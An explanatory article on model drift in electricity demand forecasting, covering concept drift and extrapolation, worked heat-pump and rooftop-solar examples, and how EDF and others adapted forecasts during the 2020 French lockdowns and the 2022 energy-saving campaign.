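# Model drift in AI systems on critical infrastructure: how a trained model stops representing the system it forecasts

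## How a forecasting model stops representing its system

Model drift is the loss of accuracy in a deployed model because the system it predicts has changed since training. The models discussed here are statistical models, which are formulas or programs that take their numerical settings from past data and use them to predict new cases. Companies that run electricity grids, telephone networks and wind farms use such models every day to forecast demand, check whether the grid could survive the loss of a line, or get early warning that a machine is about to fail. Meanwhile, their systems change: customers buy heat pumps and electric cars, rooftop panels cover part of a household's consumption, a data centre connects, or an owner replaces a gearbox. The software keeps producing predictions on schedule, but they are still based on the older system.

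Electricity demand is the main example. Grids store little power and many power stations need hours to start, so an operator schedules generation a day ahead, using a forecast of hourly demand. If demand somewhat exceeds the forecast, the operator draws on reserve, the generating capacity it keeps available for forecast errors and equipment failures. If demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve on a day when nearly every station is already running, the operator has few ways to avoid cutting customers off.

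### What a trained model contains

A demand model is trained on a record of past hours. For each hour, the record contains inputs X (the temperature, the time of day, the day of the week, and often the demand a day or a week earlier) and an outcome Y, the demand in that hour. Training searches for a function f that makes f(X) close to Y across the whole record, usually by minimizing the average squared difference.

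The simplest such function is a straight line through the data points. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) gives forecasting demand from temperature and time of day as its example. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages about 90% of the state's electric load and also runs more complex models. Two of its tools forecast how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, for the next two hours, the next day and the next week. The tools average the results of seven models, most of them built from decision trees (chains of if-then questions about the inputs). A neural network supplies an extra forecast for some kinds of extreme weather.

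A function of this sort, whether simple or elaborate, reproduces only how demand varied with temperature during the years of the record. Nothing in it represents a building, a boiler or a customer. It is useful for as long as demand keeps varying with temperature in the same way.

Operators commonly express the error in two forms. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted value, so a positive residual means demand exceeded the forecast. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average, over all hours, of the error's absolute size as a percentage of the measured value. If the forecast is 24,000 MW and demand is 25,000 MW, the residual is +1,000 MW and the absolute percentage error for that hour is 4%.

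### Covariate shift, concept drift and extrapolation

Statisticians describe the system behind the record by a joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) gives how often each input occurs, for instance how many hours of the year are at −5°C. P(Y|X) gives the spread of outcomes for a particular input, for instance the range of demand at −5°C on a weekday evening. Write m(x) for the mean of that spread and v(x) for its variance. Training on squared errors pushes f(x) towards m(x), and the average squared error of the model in use is then

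Σ P(x) · [ (f(x) − m(x))² + v(x) ]

v(x) is scatter that no function of these inputs could remove. The squared difference between f(x) and m(x) is the model's own error. A change in the system can enter through either factor, and the consequences differ considerably.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, so only the weight of each input in the model's average error changes. A run of cold winters, for example, gives cold hours more weight. This does little harm if the model learned the relation between X and Y accurately for cold hours, but average accuracy falls if it learned that relation only roughly because the training years contained few of them.

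Under concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. The mean m(x) moves away from f(x) at the same x, so the model's own mistake grows even if every input looks as it did in training. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) defines both terms this way and adds a third, label shift, for a change in the overall distribution of outcomes, P(Y). It also notes that these forms rarely occur alone.

Extrapolation means using a model on inputs outside the range it was trained on, whether or not the system has changed. Training never compared the model's predictions there with outcomes, so they result from the type of function used and may be badly wrong.

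An example from computing shows several of these at once. *LAVA* (2024) describes software that assigns virtual machines to servers in data centres, using a model that predicts how long each virtual machine will run. The model lost accuracy over time, and the paper gives at least two reasons. New workloads appeared that were not in the training data, and existing workloads changed their behaviour. The new workloads alter P(X) and may force the model to extrapolate, while the change in existing workloads is concept drift. Production data from the same period showed gradual shifts in resource use, which is consistent with this explanation but does not show how much each cause contributed.

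### A worked example: heat pumps

Suppose a model has learned that demand is 20,000 MW plus 300 MW for each degree below 15°C. Over several years, households replace gas boilers with heat pumps, and the true slope rises to 360 MW per degree. The residual is then 60 MW for each degree below 15°C. The table applies this to an invented year in which demand depends only on temperature and stays flat above 15°C.

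| Temperature | Days in the year | Forecast (MW) | Measured demand (MW) | Residual (MW) | Error as share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C and above | 165 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10°C | 120 | 21,500 | 21,800 | 300 | 1.4% |
| 5°C | 70 | 23,000 | 23,600 | 600 | 2.5% |
| −5°C | 10 | 26,000 | 27,200 | 1,200 | 4.4% |

This year's temperatures could have exactly the same distribution, P(X), as those of the training years. A monitor that compares incoming temperatures with the training data would then raise no alarm, however sensitive its statistical test. The change can be detected only by comparing forecasts with measured demand.

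Even that comparison can mislead if it uses only an average. The MAPE for the whole year is 1.1%, and the mean error is about 250 MW, kept down by 165 warm days with no error. On the ten coldest days, when supply is tightest, the forecast is always too low, with an error of 1,200 MW, nearly five times the mean. If the next winter is mild and those ten days are at 5°C instead of −5°C, MAPE improves to 1.0%, although the model is no better.

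Real demand also varies for reasons unrelated to heat pumps. If this ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 500 MW, a residual of 300 MW on a single day at 10°C is unremarkable. But if the days are independent, the average residual over 25 such days has a standard deviation of only 100 MW, so an average of 300 MW stands out clearly. Evidence of drift can therefore accumulate in mild weather, well before the first severe cold, provided that the operator sorts residuals by temperature and keeps their signs. MAPE is poorly suited to this because it discards the sign.

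The heat pump example counts as concept drift only because temperature is the model's sole input. If the number of heat pumps were a second input, the relation between inputs and demand could stay the same as that number rose, and the same physical change would be a covariate shift. The model would soon be extrapolating too, once the number exceeded the highest value in its training data. Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends partly on which inputs the model's designers chose.

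Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, suspect that missing inputs of this kind are a common cause of lost accuracy. They trained models on US census data and on traffic data, tested them mostly on other states or cities, and divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of training and test settings, and the changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of them. In a case that closely resembles the heat pumps, a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points when it was moved from California to Puerto Rico. Adding a single variable, ability to speak English, cut the loss to 2.1 points.

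Most of these comparisons are between places rather than across time, so the 87% does not measure the share of drift that comes from changed relations. In the one comparison across years that Liu and colleagues present in detail, from 2010 to 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and the changed relation explained only 13% of the fall. The remedy still applies to drift. When a known physical change drives the error, measuring that change may help more than fitting a more sophisticated function to the old inputs.

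### Bias and extrapolation

In its 2024 assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure, the US Department of Energy distinguished two ways a model can fail without any attacker, neither of which is synonymous with drift. Bias occurs when the training data do not match the conditions of use, and extrapolation occurs when the model has to predict beyond its training data.

A model can be biased from the first day. *AI Bias in Power Systems Domain* (2025) gives the example of a demand model that consistently predicts too little demand in rural areas because it was trained mainly on urban data. Drift creates the same mismatch between data and system after deployment. The heat-pump model matched its system when it was deployed, but the system then changed. The paper's list of what training data for power systems must represent includes seasons, times of day, the layout of the network, the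 share of renewable generation, the number of electric vehicles, the degree of automation, regulations and market structures. Several of these can change substantially within a few years, so a data set that was representative when the engineers assembled it can stop being representative without anyone having made an error.

Extrapolation can cause errors even when the system has not changed. Suppose the heat-pump model's record stops at −5°C, the original slope of 300 MW per degree still holds within that range, and a day at −15°C arrives. The straight line gives 29,000 MW. A model built from decision trees averages outcomes from the record, so it would give about 26,000 MW. The two models could be equally accurate on all the available data and still differ by 3,000 MW on this day. Both forecasts could be too low, since heat pumps lose efficiency in deep cold and many switch on electric resistance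 heaters.

Drift and extrapolation also occur together, as when growth pushes demand above every level in the historical data. For the operator, the practical difference is what data are available. After drift, new measurements of the changed system arrive every day and a model can in principle learn from them, whereas there may be no measurements for a record cold day until the day itself.

### The timing of a change, and what resembles drift

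Change can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. An abrupt change happens within hours or days, as when a large factory closes or the operator takes a transmission line out of service. The residuals jump, and the main concern is how quickly someone notices. The spread of heat pumps is a gradual change. Each week looks like the one before, so an operator who compares the model's error only with last month's may never find a reason to act. In a recurring change, the old relation returns. At 25°C, demand may be lower during an August factory holiday than in July, then return to normal in September. A model retrained only on August data would forecast too little demand at the start of September.

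The August case is close to ordinary seasonality, and the distinction between seasonality and drift depends on the training data. If the data cover several Augusts and the date is an input, the model has learned the yearly dip, so the dip is not drift. If the data cover only spring, the first summer will produce errors that look like drift, even though the grid is behaving as it does every year.

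Demand forecasts always contain some random error, so one large residual is weak evidence of drift. Drift tends to leave a pattern, such as residuals of the same sign under the same conditions, week after week. *AI Bias in Power Systems Domain* similarly distinguishes random deviations from systematic ones that persist across similar tasks. It also warns that data drift from seasonal or demographic changes in consumption can go unnoticed where automated pipelines prioritize operational efficiency.

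A faulty sensor can produce a very similar pattern. If a thermometer starts to read two degrees too warm, the heat-pump model, at its original slope, predicts 600 MW too little on every cold day, even though neither the customers nor the grid have changed. The remedy is to repair the thermometer. Retraining on its readings would build the fault into the model, whose forecasts would then be wrong once the thermometer was fixed. Bad inputs are common enough to take seriously. ERCOT traced most anomalies in its real-time market prices to erroneous data going into the software that dispatches power stations, and it acknowledges that its rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months.

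### How often models degrade with age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how models age on 32 data sets covering temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four hospital facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the prices of 11 stocks. They applied four standard types of model to each data set: ridge regression (a form of linear regression), random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. For each of the 128 resulting combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year of data before a random date and tested it on data from a random later time. They measured ageing as the mean squared error at the later time divided by the mean squared error at training, so 1 means no change and 2 means the squared error has doubled.

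The study found degradation in 91% of the combinations. To avoid making this result inevitable, it used only data without abrupt changes in the outcome and models that began with good accuracy (an R² between 0.7 and 0.9, meaning that the model explained 70 to 90% of the variance).

The models degraded in different ways. Some errors grew slowly, while others stayed low for about a year and then rose steeply without any particular change in the data. In a third group, the median error stayed reasonable but the worst errors grew, widening the gap between good and bad outcomes, much as in the heat-pump problem. The errors of some airport and hospital models also followed seasonal cycles, although the underlying data showed no visible season. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a more strongly seasonal error, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year.

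Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from concept drift. They argue that random training dates average out any particular historical change, and that one model could stay accurate while another broke down on the same data. This seems only partly convincing. In the formula above, the harm done by a change depends on f as well as on the system, so the same drift should affect two models differently. A model trained on one year of data also has only one winter to learn from, and its later errors may reflect that short record more than any change in the system. The 91% is best read as the share of combinations in which error grew with age for any reason, whether mildly or severely. None of the data came from a power grid, and the deployments were simulated.

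The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of models that predicted, at emergency admission, whether patients would die in hospital. The study used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, from 2016 to 2018. The models' performance declined gradually, but they remained effective for more than a year after training. Demand forecasting is only loosely comparable, but the result suggests that a model's good performance in its first year is weak evidence of how it will perform in its third.

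A model's initial accuracy may also be a poor guide to how well it will hold up. Holzinger and Colletti trained many types of neural network on American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews, and abstracts of scientific papers, then tested each on later periods. The models with the highest accuracy within the training period tended to lose it fastest, apparently because they relied on fine details specific to that period. Images and text differ greatly from grid measurements, but the result still gives buyers reason to be cautious about selecting a model by its score on recent data.

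However, *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) found that less frequent retraining maintained forecast accuracy and reduced computing costs. It compared schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none, using ten models and two large retail sales datasets, one with 28,298 daily series and the other with 15,053 weekly series. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that the forecasts also remained stable, in some cases with no retraining.

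These results contradict Vela and colleagues less directly than they appear to. The retail models are "global", meaning that one model learns from thousands of products together, and patterns shared by so many series are likely to outlast a change in any one of them. Such models also commonly take recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts partly reflect a change even while the trained function stays fixed. A demand model that includes yesterday's load has some of the same protection, but less on the first very cold day after a mild week, when yesterday's load reveals little about the new slope. A grid operator also cannot spread its risk over 28,298 products, because all its customers draw on the same supply in the same cold hour. ERCOT expects to spend significant effort tuning its models "on a continuous basis" because the grid is evolving, sometimes very fast.

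## Electricity demand in France during the 2020 lockdowns

In March 2020, the French government closed non-essential businesses and ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. Electricity demand dropped within days, and forecasts stayed too high. EDF, the country's main electricity provider, forecasts mostly with generalized additive models, which add up separate smooth effects of temperature, calendar and recent demand. Their mean absolute percentage error is usually about 1%, but it was about 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, by Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude of EDF (2020), reports these figures and tests several fixes on data from that spring.

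### The relations that broke

The lockdowns caused concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the value it forecasts. The weather and calendar inputs stayed ordinary. A Tuesday in late March at 10°C resembled many earlier Tuesdays in the record, but demand was well below what they would suggest.

Demand normally climbs steeply on working-day mornings, as offices, schools and factories open, and climbs later and more gently on Saturdays. During the lockdown, the working-day curve moved towards the Saturday curve in both France and Italy. Demand at a given temperature also fell because closed workplaces used less power.

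The EDF model takes demand one day and one week earlier as inputs, so its inputs reflected the drop from the second day. This had only a limited benefit because training had fitted a separate coefficient to the previous day's demand for each day of the week. Demand normally rises sharply from Sunday to Monday and falls from Friday to Saturday. Both changes shrank during the lockdown, but the model still applied the old Monday rise and Saturday fall. When Obst and colleagues readjusted the coefficients on lockdown data, those for working days dropped, especially Monday's, and Saturday's rose.

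In the half-hour examined, just after 8 p.m., the coefficients for temperature and season barely changed. This is only weak evidence that demand still responded to temperature in the same way, because the procedure for updating them makes 50 to 100 small adjustments, which may affect the coefficients of the largest inputs first.

### The data and the baseline model

The researchers trained the model on national demand from January 2012 to August 2019. They used measured temperatures in place of weather forecasts, so their errors are probably smaller than those of a real day-ahead forecast. For each half-hour of the day, the model is

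demand = weekday effect + a(weekday) · demand one day earlier + b · demand one week earlier + trend + time-of-year effect + temperature effects + random error

The temperature effects include averages over past hours because buildings warm and cool slowly. Each half-hour of the day has its own model, for a total of 48. The morning rise in demand therefore appears only as the difference between one model's forecast and the next, and each model needs its own correction.

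The tests cover three periods: 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020, before the lockdown; 16 March to 15 April, when behaviour was changing fast; and 16 April to 7 June, which includes the last weeks of the lockdown and the first weeks after it. The lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March, but demand had already changed the day before.

### Updating the coefficients with a Kalman filter

A few days of data are too little to refit a whole additive model, so Obst and colleagues kept the shape of each effect fixed and adjusted only its weight. This left ten weights to track in each model. The forecast of measured demand y is θᵀz, the sum of each effect times its weight, where z is the list of effects at a given time (with a 1 for the constant) and θ is the list of their weights.

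A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking quantities that move and that one can measure only with noise. It assumes that θ takes a random step each day, with variance Q, and that each measurement contains a random error with variance σ². It also carries a figure P for the current uncertainty about θ. After each measurement it computes

θ_new = θ + [P z / (zᵀPz + σ²)] · (y − θᵀz)

P_new = P − P z zᵀP / (zᵀPz + σ²) + Q

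The last factor in the first line is the residual. The fraction in front of it determines how much the residual changes the weights. The change is larger when the weights are uncertain and smaller when the measurements are noisy.

For example, suppose a single weight θ scales the whole forecast. The fixed model gives z = 60,000 MW, θ starts at 1, P is 0.0001 (an uncertainty of 1%) and σ is 600 MW. Measured demand is 54,000 MW, so the residual is −6,000 MW. Both zᵀPz and σ² equal 360,000, so the filter corrects half of the residual and θ falls to 0.95. If the fixed model gives 60,000 MW again the next day, the new forecast is 57,000 MW.

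If Q is zero, P halves after this step, and the filter corrects only a third of the next residual, then a quarter of the one after. It is in effect averaging all past data, so after years of operation a new measurement hardly counts. A positive Q keeps P from shrinking to zero. In a third setting, Q was raised enormously on one date, the start of the lockdown, which made the old weights almost irrelevant.

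The table gives the MAPE for each version, with the root mean square error (RMSE) in brackets. RMSE is the square root of the average squared residual, so it gives large errors more weight.

| Model | 1 Sept to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1.39% (1,085 MW) | 4.83% (2,961 MW) | 3.12% (1,753 MW) |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38% (1,077 MW) | 4.81% (2,923 MW) | 2.85% (1,588 MW) |
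| Kalman filter, Q > 0 | 1.26% (979 MW) | 3.66% (2,351 MW) | 1.89% (1,002 MW) |
| Kalman filter, Q > 0, with a declared break | not applicable | 2.73% (1,902 MW) | 1.62% (854 MW) |

Updating the model on new data without forgetting old data barely improved its forecasts in the first month. Much of the best version's advantage came from a person supplying the date when demand changed. The news reported that date in March 2020, but a gradual change such as the spread of heat pumps has no single date to supply.

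The study does not report how many days the adapted model took to recover, but the errors suggest that recovery was gradual. On 16 and 17 March, the filter with a declared break had an RMSE of 2,674 MW, only 11% below the fixed model's 3,005 MW. If those figures cover the same half-hours as the monthly ones, the filter's error averaged about 1,840 MW over the other 29 days of the first period. Its error then halved in the second period. Demand was still falling in the first weeks, so each correction was partly out of date when the filter applied it.

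### Weighting several models by their past errors

Another repair leaves every model as it is and changes how much each one counts. Obst and colleagues ran up to twelve forecasters side by side and averaged them with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, write out the rule. Each day, every model receives the score

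2 · (combined forecast − measured demand) · (combined forecast − model's forecast)

and its weight is its accumulated score, if positive, as a share of all the positive ones. Suppose the combined forecast is 60,000 MW and demand turns out to be 54,000 MW. A model that forecast 55,000 MW scores +60 million, because moving the average towards it would have helped. A model that forecast 62,000 MW scores −24 million.

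A weighted average of this kind always lies between the lowest and the highest forecast. In late March nearly all the forecasts were too high, so no choice of weights could remove the error, and the combination had a MAPE of 3.01% in the first month, worse than the best Kalman filter alone. The fixed model run as if every day were a Saturday was the worst single forecaster that month, with a MAPE of 6.09%, but its forecasts tended to be too low. Adding it to the combination lowered the MAPE to 2.54% and the RMSE to 1,636 MW, the best result of any method in that period. From mid-April it no longer helped (the MAPE was 1.49% with it and 1.44% without).

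The Saturday model partly relied on hindsight, since the researchers added it after the demand curves had come to resemble Saturdays. A forecasting competition on an unnamed country's demand after the lockdown provides a more independent test of the general approach. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load* (De Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry, which applied Kalman-type updating to standard statistical and machine learning models. The entry's mean absolute error was about 8% below the runner-up's, according to *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025). The winners acknowledge that they found the final procedure by trial and error during the evaluation period.

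### Borrowing from Italy

Neither repair can work until demand has been measured under the new conditions, but Italy had locked down on 9 March, a week before French demand changed. Obst and colleagues fitted a similar additive model to Italian demand from 2015 to 2019, then adjusted its coefficients using data from 28 February to the day before the French lockdown. They multiplied the change in each coefficient by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added the result to the French model. They left out the time-of-year effect because it differs too much between countries.

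On 16 and 17 March, the correction borrowed from Italy reduced the RMSE to 1,984 MW, a third below the fixed model and well below the Kalman filter. Over the first month, however, the correction alone had a MAPE of 4.11%. From mid-April its MAPE was 6.09%, about twice that of the unrepaired model, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand. Adding French data as they arrived solved that problem, but the MAPE for the first month (2.81%) was then no better than with French data alone (2.78%). The Italian data improved the forecast only for the first few days, and this was possible only because a comparable country happened to lock down first.

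### Speed against noise

The delay before adaptation starts can be longer than these tests imply, because they assume that yesterday's demand is available today. *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2025) describes a slower schedule for French demand, in which new records arrive each Monday at 8 a.m. and run only to the previous Friday night. If that schedule had applied in 2020, the model would have received no lockdown data until 23 March, and its forecasts for the first week would have been uncorrected.

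A filter that responds faster to new data also follows more of the random error. In the numerical example, suppose the filter adds a constant share g of each day's residual to the forecast. If daily errors are independent, the RMSE in quiet times rises from 600 MW to 600 · √(2/(2 − g)). With g at 0.1, the initial error of 6,000 MW takes 22 days to fall below 600 MW, and the quiet-time RMSE is about 615 MW. With g at 0.5, the error falls below 600 MW after four daily updates, and the quiet-time RMSE is about 690 MW. With g at 0.9, one update reduces the error to 600 MW, but the quiet-time RMSE is about 810 MW.

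Wang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2020 study, measured this trade-off on French daily average demand. They trained seven forecasters on data up to 2018, kept them fixed, and used an outer layer to recombine their forecasts each day. Unlike the weighted average above, the layer could also add a constant, so it could correct an error that all seven shared. It weighted data from k days before the latest day by γᵏ, where γ is a forgetting factor. The table shows the RMSE in MW for five of the γ values tested. The nominal memory, 1/(1 − γ), is better read as an index of how fast the layer adapts than as an exact number of days.

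| Forgetting factor | Nominal memory (days) | January 2019 to 16 March 2020 | Lockdown, 17 March to 11 May 2020 | 12 May 2020 to 15 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 20 | 738 | 1,038 | 696 |
| 0.977 | 44 | 711 | 999 | 659 |
| 0.9990 | about 1,030 | 656 | 1,204 | 580 |
| 0.9997 | about 3,370 | 663 | 1,368 | 574 |
| 1 | no forgetting | 737 | 3,212 | 879 |

The 44-day memory gave the lowest error during the lockdown, but in the longer periods before and after, its error was 55 to 80 MW higher than that of a memory of about 1,030 days. Over the full two years, the longer memory had the lower error, 690 MW against 720 MW. An operator who chose by average accuracy would therefore pick the setting that adapts more slowly in an emergency.

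Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a single memory by running 16 at once, alongside the seven original forecasters, and weighting all of them by past performance. The forecast error was 623 MW before the lockdown, 1,086 MW during it (about 75% higher) and 579 MW afterwards. Keeping the original forecasters in the pool helped mainly before the lockdown, but it also keeps an old relation available in case it returns. The lockdown lasted only 56 days, so small differences between methods during that period are uncertain.

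Another remedy tested was to give the model a measure of what caused the change in demand. A pretrained model that received each new day's data still had an RMSE of 2,944 MW during the lockdown, but adding an index of how strict government restrictions were reduced the error to 1,133 MW, about as good as fast adaptation. The index could not have helped on the first day, though, because the model could not have learned the effect of restrictions from earlier years, when there were none.

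### The 2022 energy-saving campaign

French demand fell below its usual level again in the autumn of 2022. Gas supplies had fallen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, many French nuclear plants were offline, prices were at record levels, and the government asked the country to use less energy. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, estimated the drop by fitting an additive model of temperature and season to data from 2014–2017 and comparing later demand with its estimates. From 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023, demand averaged 10.6% below the model's estimate. The grid operator RTE put the reduction at 9%. The two largest sudden changes detected in the residuals since 2018 were on 10 October 2022 and 15 March 2020.

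This change took longer to set in, about five weeks from early September, and then lasted for months. It also had no single cause that a model could take as an input. In a test from September 2022 to February 2023, a fixed additive model had a MAPE of 3.5%, and a Kalman filter with a positive Q reduced it to 1.9%.

Adding a work index based on mobile phone data improved the forecasts only slightly. The data came from Orange, a network operator with 30 to 40% of the French market. The index counts people who visit an area repeatedly by day without spending the night there, a rough measure of commuting. It cut the fixed model's MAPE from 3.5% to 3.3%, and that of the best combination of models from 1.8% to 1.6%. Adapting the models therefore reduced the error far more than adding phone data did. A plausible reason is that people who turn down the heating still go to work, although the index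 also had only three earlier seasons of data, none of which included the spring lockdown. Cleaning and adjusting the phone data would take a few days, and the test did not measure the effect of that delay.

In their 2025 paper, Doumèche and colleagues let the weight of each effect vary smoothly over time. To set how fast the weights could change, they chose the settings that worked best from April to June 2020, instead of the more recent months that forecasters normally use, because the lockdown period, like the winter of 2022–23, contained a break in demand. In the winter of 2022–23, their fixed model overestimated demand, with a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 3.0%. The updated version removed most of the bias and reduced the MAPE to 1.5%.

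### Whether the old patterns returned

In the 2023 study by Doumèche and colleagues, the 15-day average of the residuals left its normal range only during the lockdowns and in the winter of 2022–23, so the relationship from 2014–2017 still described total demand fairly well between those periods. The average is weaker evidence about how demand varied within the day, since that pattern could have changed without moving the average.

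The evidence for the years since is indirect. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (Drobac, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed additive model with a Kalman-updated one from January 2024 to June 2026. The next table lists the RMSE of both models alongside those from the earlier studies. Comparisons between rows are rough because the models differ and Drobac and colleagues forecast two days ahead.

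| Period | Source | Fixed model (MW) | Kalman-updated model (MW) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | Obst and colleagues | 1,085 | 979 | 10% |
| Mid-March to mid-April 2020 | Obst and colleagues | 2,961 | 1,902 | 36% |
| September 2022 to February 2023 | Doumèche and colleagues | about 2,300 | about 1,400 | 39% |
| January 2024 to June 2026 | Drobac and colleagues | 1,504 | 1,280 | 15% |

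The gain from updating in 2024–2026 is much closer to the gain in an ordinary winter than to the gain in either crisis. Part of it may come from correcting the additive model's poor description of the weather's effect, rather than from tracking drift. Drobac and colleagues also built a model with a richer description of how temperature and demand had moved over the preceding days and weeks. Without a Kalman filter, this model had an RMSE of 1,260 MW, slightly better than the updated additive model, although it still reweighted its components daily. Adding the filter reduced the RMSE to 1,168 MW. The fixed model in this comparison was trained on 2018–2023, which includes both crises, so its results cannot show whether demand returned to the relation of 2019 after the energy-saving campaign or settled at a new one.

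Accuracy has recovered with continual updating. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) report in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load* that an adaptive additive model using real weather forecasts had day-ahead errors of 1,085 MW in 2023 and 961 MW in 2024. Dumas works at RTE and Thorey at Enedis, which runs most of the local distribution network. The paper justifies continual updating by citing recent crises and two slower changes, the electrification of more uses and the growth of renewable energy. It also notes that the influence of cloud cover, one of the model's inputs, may vary because clouds affect both how much electricity people consume and how much they generate for themselves.

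## Rooftop solar that demand meters do not show

Clouds affect a grid twice, because they change how much electricity people use and how much their own panels produce. A grid operator's meters record only the difference. Engineers call panels on a customer's premises behind-the-meter generation, and they call what is left for the grid to serve net load:

net load = consumption − behind-the-meter generation

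While panels were rare, net load was almost the same as consumption, so a model of one was in effect a model of the other. As panels spread, operators keep the same meters and often still call the measured quantity "demand", although it depends more and more on sunshine. This change is gradual, unlike the French lockdown, which began on a specific date. New England had less than 80 MW of solar capacity in 2010 and about 7,300 MW at the end of 2023, according to *Solar Power Impact*, published by the region's grid operator, ISO New England.

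By the end of 2025, New England had nearly 9,600 MW of solar capacity, of which only about 13% reported its output in real time. According to ISO Newswire's *How does ISO-NE track production from ‘behind-the-meter’ and other solar resources?* (2026), about 2,800 MW reports after the day is over, more than 400 MW reports monthly, and more than 5,100 MW never reports. ISO-NE, the grid operator, estimates this last group's output from distribution company and state records.

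The term "behind-the-meter" has three meanings within the same organisation. The control room applies it to everything without real-time data, about 8,300 MW. The market's administrators exclude plants that report daily, leaving about 5,500 MW, and the long-term planners count only the 5,100 MW that never reports. A forecaster who trained a model on the control room's definition but took capacity from a planning report would miss about 3,200 MW of panels.

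### How the error depends on the sky

Suppose midday consumption is 10,000 MW in any weather, and engineers trained a model when the region had 1,000 MW of rooftop solar. The model takes the weather forecast as an input, so it learned that net load is lower under a clear sky. Solar capacity then grows to 3,000 MW. For simplicity, the table also uses 10,000 MW for consumption after dark.

| Conditions | Panel output | Old model's forecast (MW) | Net load with 3,000 MW of panels (MW) | Residual (MW) |
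|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear midday | 70% of capacity | 9,300 | 7,900 | −1,400 |
| Cloudy midday | 15% of capacity | 9,850 | 9,550 | −300 |
| After dark | 0% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

As with the heat pumps, this is concept drift because capacity is not among the inputs. Retraining on data from the larger fleet would remove the 1,400 MW error, but it would not make the forecast less sensitive to cloud. The difference between a clear and a cloudy midday has grown from 550 MW to 1,650 MW, so if the weather service predicts sunshine and the day turns cloudy, even an up-to-date model's demand forecast is wrong by three times as much as before. In the notation used earlier for the average squared error, retraining can correct the shift in the mean m(x) but not the growth in the scatter v(x). The part of v(x) that comes from misjudged cloud grows with the square of capacity, so it is now nine times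 as large.

Many models also take the previous day's demand as an input. During a run of clear days this hides the drift, because yesterday's low midday demand already reflects the new panels. Suppose the model has learned that cloud raises midday demand by 550 MW. On the first cloudy day it forecasts 7,900 + 550 = 8,450 MW, which is 1,100 MW below the actual demand of 9,550 MW. When the sky clears again, it forecasts 9,550 − 550 = 9,000 MW, which is 1,100 MW too high. The two errors cancel in an average, so a check for residuals of a constant sign could miss the drift. Sorting the residuals by the change in cloud cover since the day before would reveal it.

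### Alberta, where load fell and consumption hardly did

Generators on industrial sites also lower net load, as rooftop panels do. Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025), in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, studied hourly load in 42 areas of Alberta from 2011 to 2023. They report that system load in the South planning region fell by 6.5%, but the actual loss of load was only about 0.5%, probably because of temperature. The other six percentage points or so came from new "BTF" (behind-the-fence) generation, usually a plant on an industrial customer's own site, so that consumption continued without drawing on the grid.

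The distinction matters for safe operation because that consumption can return to the grid. If an on-site generator fails, its owner may need the same power from the grid within minutes, and an operator who had counted the 6.5% as lost business would not have planned for it. The fall also follows a different daily pattern from the one rooftop solar causes, since an industrial generator can run at night.

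The paper gives the example of the Calgary region, where load fell by 0.3% because small solar installations offset population growth. That change would be easy to miss in an annual total. But new residents use power at all hours and panels produce it only by day, so the daily load curve may have changed considerably more than the total.

Ahmadi and colleagues also trained three types of model on data up to 2022 and tested their one-hour-ahead forecasts of Alberta's load in 2023. Ridge regression had an average error of 2.14% of an area's highest load. Two models built from decision trees each had an error of about 2.35%. Trees cannot forecast outside the range of past outcomes, so the new lows that a growing solar fleet keeps producing are a particular problem for them. Training one model on all 42 areas together gave the trees more varied examples and reduced their error to about 2.28%,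 while ridge regression's error rose to 2.19%. These differences are small, and the test does not separate the effect of on-site generation from the effects of wildfires and other disruptions in the same data.

### Forecast errors in Great Britain

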